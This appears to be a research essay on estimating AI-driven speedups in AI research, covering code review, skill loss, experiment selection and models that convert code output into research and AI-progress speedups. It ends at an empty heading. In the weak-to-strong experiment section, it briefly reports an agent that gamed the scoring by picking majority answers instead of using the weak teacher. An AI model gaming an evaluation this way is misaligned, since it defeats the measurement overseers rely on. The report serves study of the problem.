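Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, suggests in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (2026) that people have been using code review to solve the wrong problems. On that view, review may be the next step to be eliminated, as the invoice was at Ford. Some human review is already disappearing. Simon Willison, a programmer who interviewed members of Anthropic's Claude Code team, reports that they still review critical changes by hand but increasingly rely on automated review for the "outer layers" of the product. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* describes Claude handling style, bugs and tests while people review legal risk and security-sensitive code, and predicts that the balance will keep changing as models improve.

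Automated review is cheap enough for this. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* puts the average cost at $15–25 per review, which would pay for 9 to 15 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. It also catches errors that people miss. When Anthropic examined past incidents on claude.ai, it found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them.

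That result supports adding automated review more than it supports dropping human review. The bugs in the analysis had all reached users, so they had got past whatever checks Anthropic had at the time. The analysis doesn't show how many of the bugs that people catch would get past Claude. Claude also missed about two thirds of the bugs in the analysis.

There are reasons to expect human review to last. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, writes that review used to keep pace because an experienced engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Agents now write far faster than anyone reads. Osmani uses agents to sort incoming changes but still sees the constraint as a person's confidence that a change is right. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval means little if the person approving doesn't understand the work, and that AI review can't replace human review until somebody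 has shown it to be adequate.

They propose adding a step in which independent auditors would pick a piece of research and question the people responsible, who would have to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, releases that depend on the work would stop until they had fixed the problem. A pilot of 22 audits would take about 150 hours of a company's staff time, or roughly 7 hours per audit, and about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time. The staff time is small for a company with thousands of employees, though a failed audit could delay a project by much more.

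Each answer is probably right for some kinds of work. A chart that one researcher looks at once hardly needs a human reviewer, but a change to the code that trains a company's next model will probably need one for some time. An estimate of today's speedup should count the hours people now spend checking, plus any they have skipped and expect to make up later. A forecast for two years ahead should include both the 1-hour and the 10-hour case.

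### Second jobs of removed steps

Removing a step also removes whatever else the step accomplished, and the resulting problems can appear much later. Osmani notes that much of what teams learned from code review was an unplanned result of how they worked, so a team may not notice when that learning stops. Review also seems to prevent defects. Bodkin and colleagues cite research on three large software projects in which participation in review predicted how many defects turned up after release.

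The infrastructure help that disappeared from the invented project may also have kept colleagues in touch. One employee told Anthropic that small requests for help had created "a little mutual awareness" between colleagues, and that each request to Claude was a lost chance to work together. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are individual comments, but they suggest where problems may appear.

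Several experiments in 2026 tested what people understand after AI has written their code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. The study compared an agent that edited the code directly with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. All the students then extended their games without the agent. The agent group did only slightly better on this task, and did worse once the analysis controlled for the quality of their first version.

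*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar experiment with 55 students. Those with AI scored 0.89 on the coding tasks, against 0.69 for those without it. Immediately afterwards, 48% of those with AI could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 85% of the others. Maintenance is a more practical test than recalling a line. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 77% of people who had used AI without restrictions later failed at maintenance without it, compared with 39% of those who had used it with structured support.

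The effect on juniors may take longest to appear, because they learn partly by doing the work that agents now do. *Agents That Teach* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI scored 17% lower on a later comprehension test, and those who delegated everything lost the most. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 competitive programmers, suggests the damage isn't inevitable. Signs of AI use in their practice went with slower growth in skill, except among those linked to the teams for two major international contests. The paper attributes this exception to their using AI to support their practice rather than replace it.

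Most of these experiments involved students and small tasks, and they tested people without their usual tools. A research group that still has agents may not need to remember its code, but it does need somebody who can tell when an agent is wrong. Suppose that in one project out of ten something breaks, and the group loses 15 extra hours because nobody understands the code. That adds 1.5 hours to the average project. The total rises from 26.5 hours to 28, and the speedup falls from 1.51 to 1.43, the same as if the group had never redesigned its process. An estimate based on a few months in which nothing broke would leave out this loss.

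### The productivity J-curve

Building the new workflow takes time before it saves any. Suppose a researcher works 480 hours a quarter and used to finish 12 projects of 40 hours each. In the first quarter, the researcher spends 90 hours connecting agents to the cluster, writing instructions for them and testing the result, while each project still takes 40 hours. Only 9.75 projects get done, so measured productivity falls to 0.81 of its old level. In each of the next three quarters, projects take 26.5 hours and the researcher finishes 18.1, a speedup of 1.51. Over the first year, the speedup is 1.34.

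Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve, because output dips and then climbs past its old level. The new process looks harmful if it is measured during the rebuilding, and slightly too good if it is measured just afterwards, because the later measurement leaves out the 90 hours spent rebuilding.

At the company with the doubling target, pull requests per developer rose by only about 12% when developers started using AI and took about nine months to double. He and colleagues compare this with the computers businesses bought between the 1970s and 1990s, which paid off only after the businesses had reorganised their work and trained their staff. Pull requests didn't dip at first, but counting them leaves out the time developers spent learning or setting things up. The models also improved during those nine months, and the study can't separate the effect of better models from that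 of developers adapting to AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute a similar rise in their own data mainly to better models, not to developers learning over time. If they are right, a group that waits a year could get much of the gain without the slow start.

The setup work may also recur. According to Willison, putting examples in an agent's standing instructions is no longer the best practice for Anthropic's newer models, so a group that had written such examples would have to revise them. If each year's models required another 90 hours of rebuilding, with the same dip, the researcher's long-run speedup would stay at 1.34 instead of rising to 1.51.

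## Accounting for research that would not have been done

The invented example so far assumes that the project addresses the same question whether it takes 40 hours or 26.5. But a group that can run experiments in a fraction of the old time will probably run different ones. It may test ideas it would once have only debated, start work it has put off for years, or choose questions whose answers agents can check on their own.

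Anthropic's 2025 *Claude at Work Survey* found that 27% of staff's Claude-assisted work was work that "no one would have done" without Claude, which excludes tasks a colleague would have picked up. People answered in bands 20 percentage points wide, so if Anthropic used the middle of each band, the true average could be anywhere from 17% to 37%. Staff used Claude in 59% of their work, so new work came to roughly 16% of everything they did. The share has probably grown since then, because the models were much weaker than today's.

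An estimator has to decide how to count this work. The answer differs somewhat between the three kinds.

| Change | Counting it at its old time cost | Leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Taking up long-deferred work | Overstates the gain, sometimes enormously | Understates it by whatever the work is worth |
| Running more experiments with less selection | Overstates it, because the average experiment is less promising | Understates it if the extra experiments produce findings |
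| Moving to questions agents can check | Overstates it, because speedups are largest here | Usually understates it, but can hide a loss if people neglect other questions |

### The 800 fixes

Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors (failures when one program sends a request to another) by a factor of 1,000. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years. At 230 eight-hour days a year, that is 7,360 hours, or about 9 hours per fix.

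Anthropic doesn't say how much of the engineer's own time the fixes took. Suppose they took 40 hours of a 160-hour month, and the engineer spent the other 120 hours on work that AI doesn't speed up.

| Measure | Hours credited for the fixes | Uplift for the month |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | None, because they were not on the old list | 1 |
| Uplift in value, if the fixes are worth 40 hours of other work | 40 | 1 |
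| Uplift in value, if they are worth 400 hours | 400 | 3.25 |
| Uplift on new tasks | 7,360 | 46.75 |

If people chose sensibly, the fixes were worth between 40 and 7,360 hours of ordinary work, because the engineer thought they were worth a week and nobody had thought they were worth four years. The upper limit may be much lower, because a few bugs often cause most of the errors. Suppose 80 of the 800 fixes removed 90% of the errors and would have taken about 736 hours by hand. If Anthropic knew this and still put them off, removing 90% of the errors was worth less than 736 hours to the company. Assuming that the harm is proportional to the number of errors, removing nearly all of them was then worth less than about 820 hours, and the uplift in value is at most 5.9. This limit does not apply if nobody had realised how little work a partial fix would take, or how much trouble the errors caused.

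The value also depends on what the company would have done otherwise. If it would have lived with the errors, Claude's work accounts for the whole reduction. If engineers would have fixed the worst 80 bugs by hand that spring, Claude saved time on 736 hours of work that would have been done anyway, but the other 720 fixes removed only the last tenth of the errors. If someone would have written a program that resends failed requests, most users might have noticed little difference between that program and the 800 fixes.

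Even the four-year figure depends on who would have done the work. Anthropic attributes it partly to how slowly people solve other people's bugs. If each bug had instead gone to someone who knew the code and needed 3 hours, the total would have been 2,400 hours, about a third as much. An estimate of research speed also depends on whether the errors slowed research at all. They did if they caused researchers' own jobs to fail, or if engineers kept leaving research projects to deal with complaints.

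A single case like this is also weak evidence about a whole company. A technical staff of 1,000 works 160,000 hours a month, so even counting the fixes as the full four years of work would add less than 5% to the company's uplift on new tasks.

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff about their output on the kinds of projects they would have worked on "regardless". The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. This wording excludes most work like the 800 fixes, so the answer should be closer to uplift on old tasks. People may still have shifted towards easier tasks within those projects, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

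Some deferred work is worth doing because it speeds up something else. Anthropic classed 8.6% of tasks in its coding agent in 2025 as small repairs that people would usually put off, and staff also mentioned building small tools to speed up other tasks. If a tool takes 2 hours to build and saves 15 minutes on every later project, the hours spent on those projects already include the saving. An estimator who measures those hours and then adds a separate value for the tool counts the same gain twice.

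### Running more experiments instead of choosing carefully

Choosing experiments carefully is worthwhile when running them takes a lot of researchers' time. Suppose a researcher works 160 hours a month, and an experiment picked without much thought has a 10% chance of producing a finding. Spending 4 hours on the choice raises that chance to 20%. The rest of the experiment took 36 hours before AI and takes 2 hours now.

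| | With careful selection | Without selection |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per experiment before AI | 40 | 36 |
| Findings per month before AI | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| Hours per experiment with AI | 6 | 2 |
| Findings per month with AI | 5.3 | 8 |

Before AI, it made sense for the researcher to choose experiments carefully, but now running 80 a month and choosing them less carefully produces more findings. Uplift on old tasks is 6.7, because a carefully chosen experiment takes 6 hours instead of 40. Uplift on new tasks is 18, because the 80 experiments take 160 hours instead of the 2,880 they would have taken without AI. Findings have risen tenfold, from 0.8 to 8 a month. Uplift on new tasks therefore overstates the gain, because it counts the extra experiments at the time they would have taken without AI, and uplift on old tasks understates it, because it assumes that the researcher still selects experiments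 as before.

Giving up careful selection saves time only when the rest of the experiment is very quick. If careful selection takes c hours and multiplies the chance of success by k, it saves time overall when the rest of the experiment takes more than c/(k − 1) hours, which is 4 hours here. In the rebuilt version of the invented project, everything except deciding what to test still takes 22.5 hours, so researchers there should keep choosing carefully.

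An experiment at Anthropic shows what agents can do with many attempts. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the results, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the technical details. The experiment tested whether a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one, as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The strong model learned from the weak model's answers. A method scored 0% if the strong model ended up no better than the weak one, and 100% if it did as well as a model trained on correct answers.

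Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task where the model predicts which of two chat responses people prefer. Their best method closed 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, 800 hours in all, and closed 97%, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing and model use. The agents weren't cheaper than the researchers, whose time would cost $11,200 at $100 an hour, assuming eight-hour days (112 hours in total), plus their own computing. But the agents needed little of anyone's time while they ran.

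These figures don't give a speedup, because nobody knows how long the two researchers would have taken to reach 97%, or whether they would have reached it. The agents could also build on the researchers' versions of the existing methods.

The result suggests that selection can do harm. The agents succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. A group relying on its own judgement might never have tried them. Wen and colleagues call it debatable whether such problems need "taste", a researcher's sense of which ideas will work, or just a diverse set of attempts. When people didn't assign each agent a different starting direction, though, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and scored a little under three times the human result. They also did much worse when they worked from a long list of ideas written in advance. With more freedom, they ran quick, small tests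 first and dropped what failed, so they also selected among ideas, but later than a person would.

The 800 hours leave out work that people did. They chose a problem with a single clear score, built the datasets, designed the scoring and looked for cheating. On mathematics problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right, so it had the strong model pick that answer without using the weak teacher. Anthropic disqualified such entries. Wen and colleagues now see designing the evaluations as the main bottleneck. An estimate should include the hours this takes.

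The methods also carried over only partly to other problems. The best one closed 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, which was still twice the human result. The runner-up closed 75% on mathematics but made coding worse. In a limited trial, Anthropic applied one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 using its production training systems, and the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some of the 97% probably reflects tuning to that test. For now, an estimator should count the experiment as having produced a promising method for small models rather than 800 hours of a researcher's work.

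### Why compute limits the strategy

Skipping selection saves people's time but uses more computing power (compute) per finding. In the example with 80 experiments a month, a finding takes 5 experiments on average with careful selection and 10 without. Suppose the researcher has enough compute for only 20 experiments a month. Careful selection then produces 4 findings a month, and skipping it produces 2. Making the rest of the work instant wouldn't add findings in either case, so the researcher would do better to spend the spare hours choosing more carefully. Skipping selection is better only with compute for more than 53 experiments a month, about twice as many as a researcher who selects carefully could use.

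OpenAI reported that in August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since it began tracking in January 2025. The number rose as use of its coding agent grew, but OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown significantly. More compute would have allowed more experiments even without agents. The count also doesn't show whether the average experiment became smaller or less promising, so it does not measure uplift.

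An episode that same month suggests that OpenAI has plenty of experiments waiting. New security rules restricted work on its Astra model, and within a week compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training workloads OpenAI analysed. Compute for other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the drop. If a queue like this is normal, an extra experiment usually replaces another, and the gain is the difference in value between the two, which may be small.

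Anthropic similarly says that work with capable models has led to far more ideas, tools and simulations than it has the capacity to pursue. Making research easier to carry out also makes it easier to come up with things to try, so researchers still have to choose among them.

Selection becomes more important again when an idea has to work on a large model. In the weak-to-strong experiment, each training run took less than two hours because the models were small. Wen and colleagues warn that an idea's success or failure on small models may not carry over to large ones. A group can try hundreds of ideas at small scale but may be able to test only a handful at full scale, so somebody has to choose which ones to test.

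### Whether people have to do the choosing

Estimates based on time shares often assume that people will keep choosing experiments themselves, at their old speed. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this assumption for part of the task. They gave AI models and human experts eight research problems, such as improving the data for training a language model. Each model or expert chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, an AI processor. They recruited 24 experts and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

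The main measure is how much less compute a model needs to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. An average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert.

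For this kind of problem, designing experiments is no longer a fixed human task, and the benefit goes beyond the hours people save on it. Suppose the invented project's 60 hours of waiting are for experiments that each depend on the last. With 26.5 hours of human work, the project takes 86.5 hours, compared with 100 before AI, a speedup of 1.16. If an agent could choose the runs 2.3 times as efficiently, the wait would fall to about 26 hours and the speedup would rise to 1.9. This gain applies only to waiting time. The experts and models in the test ran one experiment at a time, and Jaffe and Sherburn caution that a factor of 2.3 means the same results in half the time or less on the same hardware, not in the same time on half the hardware.

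A researcher at an AI company seldom has a score that can be trusted completely. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two Claude models in four of the problems, the models had to work out their own measure of progress, and their efficiency fell by roughly half. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the experts had seen their scores. The models were also worse than the strongest experts at telling a real improvement from random variation, and Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

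Jaffe and Sherburn found no sign of new inventions in the 540 official AI submissions they classified, which mostly adjusted or combined known methods. None of the human submissions qualified as an invention either, so the finding isn't evidence that people would have done better in the same conditions.

Agents, like people, can also select experiments carefully instead of trying everything. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it wrote down predictions and decided in advance when to stop a failing run. It needed about 28% less compute to reach the same score, although this difference too could be due to chance. The total cost of an attempt rose by 53%, which a group short of compute may find worthwhile.

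*TasteVal* does not cover choosing which problem to work on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models judge which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among researchers. This measures agreement with experts, not whether the proposals would have produced useful results, so a model with unusual but good judgement would also score badly. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write.

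An estimator should therefore divide "deciding what to test" into choosing a problem and designing experiments. Assuming a speedup of 1 (no speedup) is out of date for designing experiments on problems with a clear score. The assumption is still reasonable for choosing problems, but estimators should revisit it every few months.

### Moving towards questions agents can check

Agents are most useful where they can test their own work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains that an agent that can easily write and run tests will notice most of its mistakes and keep improving, so poor decisions along the way do little harm. In the post's trials, agents using models from early 2026 completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on large software projects, from instructions that took an hour or two to write. On an AI research task that needed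 good ideas, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress.

Most AI research isn't easy to check in this way. Redwood Research points out that it usually needs either expensive experiments or a fair amount of judgement. But researchers have a reason to choose questions that agents are good at. Anthropic's staff said in 2025 that they tended to give Claude work they could verify easily, and Anthropic picked the weak-to-strong problem because it had an objective score. Nobody seems to have measured how much this has changed which questions researchers choose.

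A shift like this can make AI look far more useful than it is. Suppose a researcher splits a 40-hour week equally between questions that agents can check and questions that need judgement. AI then makes the checkable work ten times faster, and the researcher now spends 32 hours on it and 8 on the rest. Uplift on old tasks is 1.8 and uplift on new tasks is 8.2. The uplift in value depends on how well answers to one kind of question can substitute for answers to the other.

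| Elasticity of substitution | Uplift in value with the best division of time | Uplift in value with 32 hours on checkable questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.5 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the researcher achieves less than before AI despite doing 16 times as much checkable work, because the other questions now get 8 hours instead of 20. The usual bounds fail here because the researcher has divided the time badly, perhaps finding a rising score more satisfying than an unclear result.

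Wen and colleagues hope for the opposite effect. They argue that every hour a researcher spends on a well-specified problem is an hour not spent on vaguer, riskier ones, and that agents can take over the well-specified problems. In the example, the researcher could do the same amount of checkable work as before in 2 hours and spend the other 38 hours, nearly twice as many as before, on questions that need judgement. Both responses are plausible, and logs of agent use can't show which one occurred, because they record only the work people gave to agents. An estimator also needs a list of the questions a group worked on before and after adopting agents, including the ones it dropped.

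## Checking the estimate against output

The estimates so far start from how researchers spend their hours. An estimator can check them by picking something the group produces, finding out how much more of it the group makes than before AI, and working out what speedup would explain the increase.

In the invented project with 5 hours of checking, a researcher finishes projects 1.51 times as fast. If each project still needs the same amount of code, the researcher writes 1.51 times as much code in the same period. If the group's records instead show eight times as much, the average project must contain about 5.3 times as much code as before, so the estimate leaves out a large change in what the projects consist of.

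Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. In a July 2026 note, Kwa tries to work out how large a gain the figure nevertheless implies.

### From eight times the code to a speedup

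Kwa divides research into coding and everything else, and assumes that AI helps only with coding. The simplest version sets the elasticity of substitution to 1, so people go on dividing their time as they did before AI. If coding took a share s of that time and people now write M times as much code, then

researcher speedup = M^s

If researchers spend half of their time on coding and produce eight times as much code, the speedup is 8^0.5, or 2.83. In Greenblatt's terms, this is a serial labor acceleration.

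The result depends heavily on s, the share of time that coding took before AI, and the 50% that Kwa uses throughout is only a rough figure. Eight times as much code implies a speedup of 1.87 if s is 30%, 2.3 if it is 40% (as in the invented project) and 4.29 if it is 70%. The speedup exceeds 2 only if s is more than a third.

### Why the elasticity hardly matters

The elasticity of substitution, e, matters far less when the estimator starts from the amount of code than when starting from a coding speedup.

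The amount of code people write depends on how fast they write it and how long they spend on it. If coding is b times faster and its share of time goes from s to s₁, then M = b × s₁/s. The CES formula gives the later share, and substituting it leaves

M = b^e / U^(e − 1)

where U is the researcher speedup. The estimator knows M and can pick a value of e, so this equation and the CES formula together determine both b and U. With e = 2 and s = 0.5, for example, U is 0.5 + 0.5b and M is b²/U. Setting M to 8 gives b = 4.8 and U = 2.9.

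The first four columns below come from Kwa. The last column shows the CES formula's result if the estimator instead knows that each hour of coding produces eight times as much.

| e | Coding speedup needed for 8 times the code | Coding share after AI | Researcher speedup | Researcher speedup if coding is 8 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | – | – | 1.78 |
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 | 2.0 |
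| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 | 5.7 |

If the elasticity of substitution is between 0.5 and 2, producing eight times as much code implies a research speedup of 2.75 to 2.91, while coding eight times as fast implies a research speedup of 2.18 to 4.5.

Changing e has two effects that nearly cancel. If e is low, extra code is worth little without more of the other work, so people shift their time away from coding. They could then write eight times as much code only if coding had become enormously faster, which would free a lot of time for everything else. If e is high, extra code is worth more, but people spend most of their time coding, so a modest speedup is enough to produce eight times as much.

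They cancel so well partly by luck. In the title of Kwa's note, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the elasticity. When the elasticity is close to 1, the effect of changing it is proportional to −ln M + (ln M)²/2, which is zero at M = e² ≈ 7.39 and only 0.08 at M = 8. With 20 times the code, the same method would give 3.4 for an elasticity of 0.5 and 6.0 for an elasticity of 2. Kwa estimates that Anthropic's code output may have passed ten times the old level by the end of June 2026, if it kept growing at the same rate. Anyone who repeats the calculation on later figures will therefore need a better estimate of the elasticity.

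If the elasticity is zero, the amount of code cannot grow eightfold, because code can grow only as fast as the other work. If coding used to take half of the time, the other work can at most double.

An elasticity (e) slightly above zero is possible in theory, but at e = 0.1, coding would have to be about a million times faster. At e = 0.3, Anthropic's researchers would spend only 3.5% of their time coding, which Kwa finds implausibly low. He thinks they still spend more than 17% of their time coding and that coding is less than 23 times faster, so e should be at least 0.5. Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the share of time its researchers now spend coding. A share near 50% would point to an elasticity of about 1.

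### Low-stakes and high-stakes code

So far the model treats every line of code as equally valuable and equally easy to speed up. Kwa's other version divides code into low-stakes code, such as a quick chart, and high-stakes code, such as part of a training system. It assumes the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so if AI makes low-stakes code 27 times faster to write, it makes high-stakes code 3 times faster to write. Kwa also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the two kinds, because a researcher can't easily replace a working training system with more charts.

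Suppose people used to divide their coding time equally between low-stakes and high-stakes code. For them to write eight times as many lines overall, AI would have to make low-stakes code 22.6 times faster to write and high-stakes code 2.8 times faster. People would then spend about a quarter of their coding time on low-stakes code. They would write about 12 times as much low-stakes code as before and about 4 times as much high-stakes code. Under the CES formula, this mix is worth 6.2 times as much as the old code. Since coding is half the work, the researcher speedup is the square root of 6.2, or 2.49.

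| Share of old coding time on low-stakes code | Low-stakes speedup | High-stakes speedup | Researcher speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4 | 2.1 | 2.33 |
| 70% | 13.8 | 2.4 | 2.39 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 2.8 | 2.49 |
| 30% | 44.9 | 3.6 | 2.66 |

Kwa considers shares outside this range implausible, which leaves a speedup of 2.33 to 2.66. The split lowers the estimate because most of the extra lines are now less valuable code. It also makes the estimate more sensitive to the assumptions. If low-stakes code took 30% of coding time, varying the elasticity between the two kinds of code from 0.5 to 2 changes the speedup by about 17% either way. The cube root is also a guess, and Kwa offers no measurement to support it.

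### How the speedup could be below 2

In the simplest version of the model, the speedup falls below 2 if useful code has grown less than fourfold. For that to happen, wordiness and low-value code would together have to account for half of the reported increase.

METR's early-2025 experiment provides some evidence on wordiness. The ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use it (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing 8 by 1.83 gives the allowance of about 4.4 mentioned earlier, and the model with two kinds of code then gives a speedup of 1.84 to 2.08.

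Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the figure by much more than a factor of 2. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, then 5.8 and 8.0 times in the next two quarters. AI already wrote most of the code when the figure was 2.5, and newer models don't seem much wordier, so wordiness can't explain most of the later growth. This is a good argument against a factor of 4 or 5, but a factor of 2 is still possible and would be enough to bring the simple estimate down to 2. Kwa also points out that researchers who produce code very quickly may no longer have time to read it, which could make it more bloated.

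Barely useful code, the coding equivalent of a Cadillac task, is harder to measure. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. In the CES formula, each extra line is already worth less than the last, but the value may fall faster than the formula predicts.

If people choose their work sensibly, such code has a minimum value. Most people at METR get less than a 25-fold speedup on it, according to Kwa. An hour spent on it should be worth at least as much as an hour of ordinary work, so code that would have taken 25 hours by hand is worth at least one hour of ordinary work, or 4% of those 25 hours. If half of the eightfold output were worth only 4% as much as ordinary code, useful output would still be 4.16 times its old level and the speedup would be 2.04. If three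 quarters of the output were worth that little, the speedup would be 1.5.

People may not choose sensibly, though. Kwa suggests that researchers may write more code with agents than helps their research, because it is fun. This would break the link between code and value that the calculation relies on, and the problem probably gets worse as the tools get faster. Code quality raises a similar doubt. Many at Anthropic thought that Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all staff agreed.

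Kwa's figure of 8 is an average over everyone who merged code in the past twelve months, so it may not describe the median contributor. Suppose that ten people used to write equal amounts of code, and nine now write three times as much while one writes 53 times as much. The average increase is eightfold, but taking the square root for each person separately gives an average speedup of 2.29, well below the 2.83 obtained by taking the square root of 8. The figure also depends on who contributes. It would fall if sales staff began merging a little code, and rise if occasional contributors stopped. Kwa thinks that large distortions of this kind are unlikely.

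Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, accepts that a speedup of 2 is plausible but thinks one metric shifted Kwa's views too much. Rush suggests the code may be 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it may have very little value. Useful output would then be closer to 2.5 times its old level, which implies a speedup of about 1.6. Rush is also more worried about which people the average covers.

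Evidence from software outside AI research supports this caution. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that developers on GitHub wrote 17 times as many lines of code after adopting AI tools but published only 1.3 times as many releases. With a coding share of one half, Kwa's simple formula would convert that 17-fold increase into a speedup of 4.1. Releases are a poor measure of value, and Anthropic's engineers may waste less code than these developers, but the gap is large enough to show that line counts can be very misleading.

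Taking all of this into account, Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. A range from about 1.5 to 3 seems reasonable. The band of 2.75 to 2.91 reflects only the uncertainty about elasticity, which is one of the smaller sources of uncertainty.

### What redesign does to the estimate

Kwa's model has two fixed kinds of work, coding and everything else, and assumes that only coding gets faster. Kwa treats this as a conservative choice. If AI made the other work 1.3 times faster, the estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. A group that rebuilds its process also removes some of the non-coding work and adds new work, and the model includes neither change.

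Suppose a 40-hour week has 20 hours of coding and 20 of other work, and the group now writes eight times as much code. If 5 of the other 20 hours went to infrastructure help and watching runs, and the rebuilt process no longer needs either, the 15 hours of useful work can expand to 20. Its output rises by a third, and the researcher speedup is 8^0.5 × 1.33^0.5, or 3.27. But if agents need 5 hours of checking a week and no tasks have been eliminated, the other work has to fit into 15 hours, and the speedup is 2.45.

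| Hours of new checking per week | No old steps removed | 5 hours of old steps removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 | 3.27 |
| 5 | 2.45 | 2.83 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.31 |

These figures assume that checking takes time away from other work. If researchers check code during the 20 hours they count as coding, the estimate doesn't change, because the eightfold figure already reflects the time spent checking. An estimator therefore needs to know whether researchers count checking as coding. If review becomes more of a bottleneck, the lower rows of the table will become more relevant.

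Working backwards from code avoids one problem with time shares, because the estimator doesn't have to list the steps of coding or guess how much faster each one is. The eightfold increase already includes the effect of any coding steps that have disappeared. The method can't detect steps that disappeared outside coding, so the estimator still has to examine the process to find those.

### From researcher speedup to AI progress

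A researcher speedup of 2.83 doesn't make AI progress 2.83 times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power. Greenblatt's conversion, in the Redwood Research post about Mythos Preview, has two steps. The pace of algorithmic research is

(researcher speedup)^0.55 × (growth in compute for experiments)^0.45

The exponents add up to 1, so if researchers became twice as fast and also had twice the compute for experiments, research would go twice as fast. With the same compute, researchers who are twice as fast speed it up by only 2^0.55, or 1.46. Greenblatt then assumes that two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one third from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. With compute held fixed,

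AI progress = 2/3 × (researcher speedup)^0.55 + 1/3

The original estimate for the invented project, with faster coding and no redesign, was a speedup of 1.43. In the rebuilt version, the speedup was 1.27 with 10 hours of checking and 1.78 with 1 hour. If all of a company's research were like this project, AI progress would be about 1.14 times as fast under the original estimate, 1.09 times as fast with 10 hours of checking, and 1.25 times as fast with 1 hour.

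The speedup of 1.78 is 40% higher than the speedup of 1.27. Raising both to the power of 0.55, to account for the benefit lost while faster researchers wait for compute, reduces the difference to 20%. Adding the same third to both reduces it to 14%. An error in the hours of checking therefore matters much less for a forecast of AI progress than for an estimate of productivity.

But the exponents are themselves uncertain. Greenblatt considers 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, and also the reverse.

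| Exponent for labour | Progress at 1.27 | At 1.43 | At 1.78 | At 2.83 | Researcher speedup that doubles AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 1.24 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.09 | 1.14 | 1.25 | 1.51 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.12 | 1.19 | 1.33 | 1.71 | 3.7 |

For a speedup of 1.78, changing the exponent moves the result from 1.13 to 1.33. Changing the checking time from 1 hour to 10 hours at Greenblatt's central exponent moves the result less. The formula also describes the pace at one moment and leaves out the diminishing returns that come as ideas get harder to find. Greenblatt trusts it only for increases of less than about 30-fold.

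Kwa converts a researcher speedup of 2.83 into a speedup of 1.77 in research with a given amount of compute. This is higher than the 1.51 in the table because Kwa uses only the first step. Doubling the pace of research with a given amount of compute would take a researcher speedup of about 3.5. Doubling the pace of AI progress as a whole would take 5.3. Greenblatt understands that a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, requires about 8.

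### Anthropic's twofold threshold

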